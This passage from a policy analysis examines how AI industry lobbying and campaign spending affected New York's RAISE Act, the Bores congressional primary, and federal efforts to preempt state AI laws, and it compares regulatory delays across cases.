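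Researchers could also compare state legislators who planned to run for Congress with those who did not. Leading the Future spent mostly on congressional races, so the first group had more to fear from it. Suppose 20% of each group sponsored an AI safety bill every year before the network's launch. If the share afterwards fell to 12% among those planning to run and to 18% among the others, the difference of six percentage points would be an estimate of the deterrent effect.

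That estimate could still be wrong. Legislators with national ambitions may have followed their party's leaders or waited for Congress to act. Those without such ambitions may also have been frightened by reports about the New York race, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. Most bills fail, so to establish a delay, the researchers would also have to show that at least one of the abandoned bills would probably have become law.

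## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor

Alex Bores, the New York House candidate on whom the two AI networks spent $21.3 million, was the main state Assembly sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Leading the Future began its campaign against him in November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding what to do with the bill. The campaign could have weakened the act or deterred other legislators from writing similar bills.

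### The bill as passed

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got the bill through both houses on 12 June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) at a cost above $5 million.

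Duties applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a covered model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would therefore have had no duties. A large developer could not have escaped the law by releasing only a distilled copy of its best model.

The RAISE Act required a developer, before releasing a model, to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person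 did it.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of the developer's controls counted if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The bill lost two of Bores's four original aims before the legislature passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that amendments had removed outside audits and whistleblower protections. Bores's office thought state labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both removals to the governor's rewrite, but the passed text contains neither provision, so lobbying of Hochul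 cannot explain their removal.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's legislature customarily waits for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her. Berman and Oberfield (2025) report that Hochul received the RAISE Act only in December. In 2023, she also waited from June until late December before vetoing a ban on non-compete agreements, according to MultiState. A controversial bill can easily wait six months in New York regardless of who is lobbying.

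SB 53 became law in September, during the wait, which gave Hochul an option she had not had in June. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of it. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused. A New York governor can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the following year. Legislators won back several clauses, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

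| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Does the final law match SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for covered models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes |
| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | Yes |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Yes |
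| Safety plan | Must describe protections and tests | Must describe in detail how the developer handles catastrophic risk | Almost |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | No, SB 53 normally allows 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Only for a first violation |
| Registration | None | Large developers must register and pay a fee | No |
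| Regulator's power to add reporting duties | None | Yes | No |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | No, SB 53 started a year earlier |

The most important provision lost was the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Under the final law, a developer can release a model it considers unreasonably dangerous, as long as it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own safety plan.

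Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, but it applies to fewer events. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that the final definition of an incident matches California's, which counts unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model in 2027 and had not yet used them, the developer might not have to report the theft.

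The revenue test also exempts some companies from the heaviest duties. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million training a frontier model and earns $50 million a year. The passed bill would have treated it as a large developer, but the final law requires only incident reports and a basic report on each new model. City & State points out that the original test would also have covered more developers in China, which tend to have lower revenues.

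Gluck notes that the added registration duty requires privately held developers to tell the state who has owned at least 5% of the company in the past five years. Officials will then know which investors have a stake in the companies they regulate, which could help them judge who is behind a campaign.

### Almost 19 months from passage to effect

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 568 days after the legislature passed it. Hochul signed it 190 days after it passed, 378 days before it takes effect.

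The passed bill also gave developers 90 days to prepare, so not all of this is delay. If Hochul had signed it on the day it passed, it would have taken effect in September 2025, almost 16 months before the final date. Counting from when she did sign, the effective date moved from 19 March 2026 to January 2027, a delay of about nine and a half months. On a literal reading, the stronger text was in force for eight days in March 2026, until she signed the amendments.

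The delay matters less in practice than it appears from these figures. The largest developers have had to publish a safety plan under California's SB 53 since January 2026, and one plan can serve both states. The delay mainly postponed the shorter reporting deadline and supervision by a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. That office also needs time to hire staff and set up the register, which is a good reason for a later start, unrelated to lobbying.

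### Who asked for the changes

The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta opposed the RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Google and Facebook (now Meta) were among Tech:NYC's founding members, and Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance. All three groups are industry-funded third parties, but their opposition was not manufactured, because none of them hid its connection to the industry.

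On the day Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and called aligning it with California's law "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". This statement is good evidence that the result suited Tech:NYC's members, but weaker evidence that they brought it about. Bores told City & State that some in the industry had been trying to present California's SB 53 as the ceiling for AI safety rules. If he is right, the revenue test, the lower fines and the removal of the release ban match what that part of the industry wanted, since all three came with California's text. The registration fee and the regulator's new powers went beyond California's law.

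It is unclear how much money was behind these requests. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes on the New York State Senate's website, claims that large technology firms spent "millions" on lobbying, but he was promoting his own victory, and companies' lobbying totals usually cover many bills. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for the changes. The fundraisers could have mattered because she was up for re-election in November 2026, but judging how much would require knowing who hosted them, when they took place and how much they raised.

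Leading the Future's advertisements are less likely to have changed Hochul's mind. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $118,350 against Bores in one week, and Transformer reported shortly afterwards that Hochul was considering a weaker bill. The sum was small, and the advertisements targeted Bores rather than Hochul. She may have noticed how the network treated a sponsor, but the timing alone does not show that this influenced her.

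### Alignment with California as a rival explanation

Hochul had a reasonable case for copying SB 53 even if nobody had lobbied her. Companies that operate nationally save money when two states use the same definitions, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions concern about a patchwork of rules. In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection had merit because the bill as passed relied heavily on words such as "reasonable", while California's law lists ten subjects a safety plan must cover.

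One way to test this explanation is to look at the parts of SB 53 that were stricter than the RAISE Act. A governor who only wanted to please developers would have left them out. Hochul accepted several of them:

- The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 people to just over 50.
- The minimum training cost of $100 million disappeared.
- Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model.
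- Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

This supports the alignment explanation, though not conclusively. Developers already had to do these things in California, so doing them in New York too would add little burden.

New York's alignment of the RAISE Act with California's SB 53 is also hard to separate from lobbying, because trade associations had helped to weaken SB 53 before Hochul copied it. For example, New York's cut in the maximum fine for a first violation followed the same change in California. When a second state copies the first state's law, an association can gain the concessions it won in the first without arguing for them again.

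Hochul would probably have wanted changes and a later start even without a paid campaign, because she had her own objections and SB 53 already existed. Industry money seems to have influenced the act's text, partly through California, more than its start date.

### The primary in the 12th district

The amended law was three months old when Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district voted on 23 June 2026, and the result could not change the law. Bores was running for the seat Jerrold Nadler was leaving, in a part of Manhattan so Democratic that the primary would effectively choose the next member. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, beat him by 39.1% to about 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8%.

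Reported totals for AI spending differ because they count different groups. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit counted $8 million from Leading the Future and $15 million from Public First, for a total of $23 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives over $27 million because it includes two smaller super PACs that supported Bores.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
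|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Just over $8 million |
| Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | Over $13 million (Transformer); Bloomberg gives $15 million for the whole network |
| You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
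| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

The Intercept's $21.3 million for the two networks fits the $13 million figure better than the $15 million one. The higher figure may include self-reported spending by Public First that election filings don't list as support for Bores.

These AI totals exclude former mayor Michael Bloomberg's $10 million. With that money included, the two sides spent nearly equal amounts, about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores. Bores's defeat looks like a poor result for AI groups when their spending is considered alone, because they spent more than twice as much for him as against him.

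### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future's leaders told the press that Bores had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back American AI. But Transformer reports that the group's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees and receiving support from rival super PACs.

The Leading the Future network attacked Bores for his connection to Palantir, though people connected to Palantir had also given the network money. The attack on his super PAC support was fairer, since Anthropic indirectly funded Public First, but the super PAC making the attack also had AI donors. Neither attack was an argument against the RAISE Act.

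### Why Bores lost

Bores was the underdog before the advertisements began. Lasher had worked for Nadler and had been Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, Bores had a 10% chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi, and Lasher had 61%. By the day before the vote, Bores had risen to 31% and Lasher to 68%, while the other candidates' combined chance had fallen from 29% to 1%.

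Polls moved in the same direction. Bores trailed by nine points in April, but by May the gap was four points or less, and he led in some polls. The attacks may even have helped him by turning a local race into a national story. But he could also have risen because weaker candidates faded, or because $19 million of advertising supporting him outweighed $8 million attacking him.

Bores lost by about five points, so he would have won if slightly more than 2.5% of voters had switched from Lasher to him. Hostile advertising on this scale could plausibly have moved that many, as could Michael Bloomberg's money or Nadler's endorsement. There is no good way to tell from one election which did.

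### Whether the defeat warned anyone

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes defeating lawmakers who push for tougher rules as one of the industry's aims. Leading the Future achieved that with Bores, but it gained little in policy from the winner, Lasher. AGORA lists Lasher directly after Bores among the RAISE Act's sponsors. During the campaign he supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

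The campaign did not make Bores more cautious either. In April 2026, five months after it began, he proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier AI companies to pay people whose jobs AI replaced. But his defeat kept him out of Congress, where he had wanted to require independent safety testing.

Other legislators could draw different lessons from the race. A sponsor of an AI bill might expect opponents to spend millions of dollars on attacks, but supporters to spend more than twice as much. That support may have depended on how much attention the race drew, so a little-known state senator could not count on it and might decide that even a small risk of a similar attack campaign was too high.

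Leading the Future also lost support by trying to make an example of Bores. NDTV Profit reports that its role in his defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and that OpenAI employees' anger after the race led Greg Brockman to withdraw his planned second donation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive advocacy group, predicted after the November elections that members of Congress would fear voters' hostility to AI more than the industry's money. Ben McAdams of Utah, a representative whom the network had supported, was already calling for federal guardrails.

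There is no well-documented case of a legislator abandoning an AI bill because of what happened to Bores. The campaign against him was already public when Illinois legislators passed the requirement for outside audits that New York had dropped.

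## The attempt to replace US state laws with a federal rule

Defeating the sponsor of one state's AI law has little effect on other states' laws, and Illinois soon went further than New York. Companies that dislike state AI laws therefore have a strong reason to ask Congress to override them all at once, as tobacco companies once asked state legislatures to override city laws. Supporters of preemption have pushed for this in Washington since May 2025. At first they wanted to ban state laws without any federal rules to replace them, and later they wanted a federal law that imposed its own duties.

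### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

On 14 May 2025, as part of a large budget bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ban that would have stopped state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Civil rights and consumer groups called its scope "sweeping" in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Opponents argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the ban would even block lawsuits by people an AI system had injured or defrauded.

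A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules exclude clauses that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore needed to link the ban to federal money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, reports that he first mentioned a $42.5 billion broadband programme only in passing. He tied the ban more closely to that programme after the Senate's adviser on its rules raised concerns.

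The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, later called for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her own bill would override state rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks and require large developers to manage those risks and report to the federal government, according to a summary from her office. Some senators may have objected less to overriding state laws than to having no federal rule in their place.

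Supporters next tried to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill. S&P Global (2025) lists President Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce as backers of a moratorium, through either that bill or an executive order. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

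An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money not needed for building networks. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, but the state replaced the Act before any judge ruled on it.

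| Proposal | State rules it would stop | What it would put in place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly; it threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | No duties on developers | No court ruling yet against a state AI law |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State laws that conflict with a light national standard | A "minimally burdensome" standard, if Congress passes one | A request to Congress |
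| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Split into separate bills |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement, July 2026 | Laws that conflict with a federal scheme | No new duties | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects | In a House committee |
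| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Those duties, with more on AI that helps to build AI | A summary, without full text |

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on its statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC considers a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A state law generally gives way when it conflicts with a federal one, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law for Colorado's to conflict with. EPIC, the privacy group that criticised Colorado's rewrite, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

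The Great American AI Act was a much more serious proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Companies with over $500 million in revenue would have needed an audit by a licensed outside auditor every six months, and a violation could have cost them up to $1 million a day. After four days, the total could have exceeded the highest fine in any of the three state frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which then had $15 million.

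Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for "productive dialogue".

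The sponsors then moved the safety duties into the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill counts any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas California and New York count only thefts that lead to death or injury. The bill would also give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. Companies could comment on the rules and later challenge them in court. If the preemption clause took effect before the rules were ready, states could not impose their own safety duties in the meantime.

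On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan announced that the bill would switch to floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. State and federal laws will be easy to compare when the state sets a shorter reporting deadline and otherwise matches the federal text. The comparison would be harder if federal law required reports on all thefts of model weights within 15 days, and a state required reports within 72 hours but only on thefts that hurt someone. The state law would be stricter on time but cover fewer thefts, and a court might have to decide which law was more protective.

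### The $600 billion estimate

As part of the campaign, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* on 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering the defence bill. The paper, by the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035.

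About $39 billion of the saving would come from cheaper contractors. The government spends some $1.3 trillion a decade on consultants, accountants and other professional services. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, and that national rules would increase adoption by 20%:

0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

He gave no source for the 20%. The calculation treats it as 20 percentage points, meaning one more worker in every five would use AI. If 40% of workers would have used AI anyway and preemption raised that share by a fifth, to 48%, the saving would be only $15.6 billion. The government would get the full saving only if contractors passed all of it on.

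The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will increase US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. He spread the increase over ten years, which gave about $3.2 trillion in extra output, and assumed that 17.3% of it would go to the federal government in taxes.

Penn Wharton was forecasting the whole effect of AI, not the effect of preemption. By crediting all of it to preemption, Wagener in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to the economy without it. He did not defend that assumption, and wrote only that adoption would probably "slow significantly". A more reasonable calculation would be

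extra revenue = s × $561 billion

where s is the share of AI's economic benefit over the decade that state laws would otherwise prevent. CCIA's total requires s to be 1. If state laws would prevent a tenth of the benefit, the extra revenue falls to $56 billion, and if they would prevent a hundredth, it falls below $6 billion. Wagener did not estimate s or subtract the cost of any harm that state laws might prevent.

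Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The estimate rose to $600 billion because the November version let the gains in output build up over time, as growth normally does, while the May version counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year. Wagener also lowered the estimated saving on contractors from the May figure of $65 billion. But both versions attribute all of AI's effect on growth to preemption.

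The $600 billion figure applies even less to the FRONTIER Act, because Wagener assumed that Congress would override all state laws that single out AI, while the bill would override only certain duties on the largest developers.

### Letters, surveys and lobbyists

In January 2026, 43 organisations and firms signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which asked Congress for temporary preemption. They included CCIA and two other technology trade groups, as well as Build American AI, the advertising nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. Eleven state think tanks, two groups for older people and one for veterans also signed.

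The list makes support look broader than it was. Americans for Prosperity, the veterans' group and the LIBRE Initiative, which campaigns among Hispanic Americans, belong to the political network that the industrialist Charles Koch built. Americans for Tax Reform and Digital Liberty are also affiliated with each other. Some signatories may have received money from the technology industry, but several had opposed regulation of many industries long before AI became an issue. Any such money probably increased their activity rather than changed their positions.

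Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, relies on a survey in which 65% of small businesses said they worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The worry may be sincere, but it does not show that these businesses have paid such costs or that a frontier AI law would impose any on them.

According to Tanglis and O'Grady, the number of clients lobbying in Washington on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of lobbyist hirings rose from 1,672 to 6,110. Andreessen Horowitz hired 42 lobbyists in 2025, almost as many as Google. Most of the hirings came from outside the traditional technology sector, in industries such as health care, finance and defence.

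The counts are not strong enough evidence for their claim that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The number of lobbyists grew by 66% in 2023 but by only 15% in 2025, when Congress first debated the moratorium. The lobbyists also disagreed with one another, and the Chamber, which hired the most, failed to get the moratorium it wanted. Congress has not passed an AI law, which has spared companies federal duties but also left the state laws in place.

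### The case for one national rule

There are better arguments for a national rule than CCIA's estimate. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told a panel in December 2026 that states might define AI products differently, so a company could not tell which laws applied to it. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

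Small firms would suffer most from such differences, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a firm's size. If each state's definitions required $20,000 a year in legal and engineering work, a firm selling in ten states would pay $200,000 a year. That is a fifth of revenue for a firm that brings in $1 million a year, but a negligible share for a company the size of Google. Investors might reasonably prefer a start-up that had only one set of rules to follow.

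The January letter also argued that if a few large states set rules that every developer follows, people in the other states live under laws made by legislators they cannot vote out. A federal agency may also be better at judging frontier models than several small state offices, since it can hire more specialists and use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

But the argument about small firms applies mainly to laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it would focus on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act would leave in place state rules for businesses that only use AI, so a small firm would still face most of the conflicting definitions. The state frontier laws conflict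 relatively little because New York and Illinois copied much of California's.

State legislators object that preemption would stop them from responding to new risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. In June 2026, he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the Great American AI Act's preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

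The draft's wording gave them reason to worry, even though it exempted laws on the use of AI. If a state forbade chatbots to give dangerous medical advice, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the law therefore regulated how it built the model. A judge might reject the argument, but the state would still have to defend the law in court.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the real choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal law. That was true of the 2025 moratorium and is still true of the executive order, but it is less true of the FRONTIER Act, which would impose binding federal duties on developers. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, suggested to the panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to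 add their own rules, and companies might get most of the consistency they want without broad preemption.

### Utah, Connecticut and Illinois

Fiefia also faced federal opposition. His bill, HB 286, used the same 10^26 threshold as California and placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue, who would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Developers of chatbots with a million monthly users would also have needed a plan to protect children if minors were likely to use the chatbots.

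A committee of the Utah House approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the 2027 session, so any Utah law will probably be delayed by at least a year.

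The White House letter is the best evidence that the preemption effort delayed a state rule. Most state bills fail, but this one had no recorded opposition in committee and stalled soon after the letter. However, the opposition came openly from the government, not from a paid third party. Technology companies may have asked for the letter, but there is no public evidence that they did.

CCIA, an industry-funded trade group, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, saying it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Two years earlier, he had threatened to veto Connecticut's version of the Colorado Act, so his support for regulation was not assured.

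Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which provides for outside audits, before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Almost six months earlier, the executive order had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Those threats evidently did not stop legislators from passing the bill, although some may have asked for a weaker one because of them.

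Party loyalty explains these results better than industry money does. Republicans control Utah's legislature and had reason to listen to a Republican White House, while Democrats control Connecticut and Illinois. But three states are too few to establish a pattern, and Fiefia's primary win complicates the explanation. In June 2026, four months after the White House letter, he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

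The dispute over preemption may have delayed a federal rule more than it delayed state ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the sponsors had proposed these requirements without preemption, they would have avoided the main objection from Democrats and unions, but they might have lost Republican votes. Even the less contentious parts of the package moved slowly through Congress. Eleven other bills from the draft cleared the House Science Committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

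Groups that want stricter rules also campaigned. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First, which Anthropic has helped fund. This connection does not show that Anthropic paid for the advertisements, but a voter who saw them could not have known about it. Trahan later adopted floor preemption, which was close to what Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted. The advertisements may have influenced her, though the Democratic election victory and opposition from House colleagues are at least as likely to have done so.

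### The administration's own reasons

The Trump administration had its own reasons to support preemption. It wants the United States to lead China in AI, and it generally favours light regulation. A president also gains influence over an industry when the federal government, rather than California, sets the rules.

Several parts of the paid campaign for preemption began after officials had already taken up the idea. CCIA published its May 2025 estimate 13 days after the House committee approved the moratorium. Its November estimate opened by citing reports that Congress was considering preemption. Leading the Future, which is spending on elections to get a national rule, began in August 2025, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. These efforts cannot explain why Republicans first proposed preemption, though they may have kept the proposal under consideration.

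Earlier contacts are harder to rule out. More than 3,000 people lobbied on AI in 2024, and some of the president's advisers and supporters invest in the industry. A private conversation with one of them might not appear in a lobbying disclosure. The administration and the companies may also have agreed, in which case the money bought publicity for a policy that officials wanted anyway.

Events have influenced the White House too. Bullock describes a remarkable change in its attitude after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its cyber capabilities in April 2026. Officials who had dismissed national security concerns began to take them seriously, and in early June Trump signed an order for federal reviews of new frontier models. Because the reviews are voluntary, the change places little burden on developers, but it suggests that a new capability could move the administration toward a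 policy that CCIA's reports had not recommended.

### Prospects in Congress and the White House accord

A broad preemption law is unlikely in the next Congress, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat in line to lead the Senate committee responsible for AI, has opposed overriding state laws. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit preemption.

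A strong federal law without preemption would also be hard to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto, and hopes this will lead to light regulation. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

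In the meantime, voluntary promises may take the place of a federal law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The promises are not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks them faces criticism but cannot be fined.

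The accord does not override any state law, and Illinois's audits will still become compulsory in 2028. But opponents of a federal law can now argue that Congress should wait and see whether self-regulation works. The accord could also make a later law easier to pass, as developers' voluntary safety plans may have done for SB 53. Companies that already pay an outside auditor would have less reason to fight a law that requires one.

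## How evidence and the number of affected actors change the delay

The eight cases differ most in how strong the evidence of harm was and how many parties the rule affected. In the table, strong evidence means independent studies had measured the harm. Moderate evidence means researchers had documented harm in some uses but knew less about whether the rule would reduce it. Thin evidence consists mainly of tests, expert judgement and forecasts. These ratings are rough, and people who took part in the debates would dispute some of them. The delay column gives the total delay from all causes.

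| Case | Evidence of harm | Regulated parties | Others with real costs | Industry-funded voices | Venues | Delay | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Strong | A few manufacturers; many employers for smoking bans | Shops, growers | Research committee, unions, retail groups | Legislatures, agencies, courts, a referendum | 11 to almost 24 months in the clearest cases, probably years in others | Menthol exemption, weak state laws |
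| Comments on federal rules | Varied | Varied | Varied | Nonprofits with company grants | Federal agencies | Not measured | Only single examples |
| California | Thin | About 5 to 8 | Possibly users of open models | Trade associations | Legislature, governor | 12 months | Large |
| Colorado | Moderate | Roughly 3,800 to 19,000 | Few beyond the regulated parties | Technology trade groups | Legislature, governor, federal court | 11 months | Large |
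| EU, high-risk systems | Moderate | Roughly 15,000 to 45,000 | National authorities | AI Champions Initiative, trade associations | EU institutions, standards bodies | 12 to 16 months | Small |
| EU, general-purpose models | Thin | Several dozen | Possibly firms that build on the models | The same groups | EU institutions, drafting of the code | None | Moderate, mostly in 2023 |
| 2026 elections | Thin | About 5 to 8 | Few | Super PACs and nonprofits on both sides | Electorate | None shown | None shown |
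| New York | Thin | About as many as in California | Few | Tech:NYC, AI Alliance, CCIA | Legislature, governor | About 9.5 months | Large |
| Federal preemption | Thin for frontier AI | A handful under the FRONTIER Act, far more under the moratorium | State governments | CCIA, Americans for Prosperity and co-signatories | Congress, White House, FTC, courts | Probably at least a year in Utah | None yet |

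The frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU started between zero and 12 months late, while the rules for thousands of businesses in Colorado and the EU started between 11 and 16 months late. Rules that affect more actors may therefore be delayed longer, but the two ranges overlap.

Tobacco had the longest delays even though the evidence against it was the strongest. This is partly because AI proposals are recent. The oldest one in the table dates from 2021, so nobody could yet have delayed an AI rule by the 14 years between the first strong smoking studies and the Surgeon General's report. The rest of the explanation depends on how an industry responds as the evidence against it grows.

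### What an industry gets for its money

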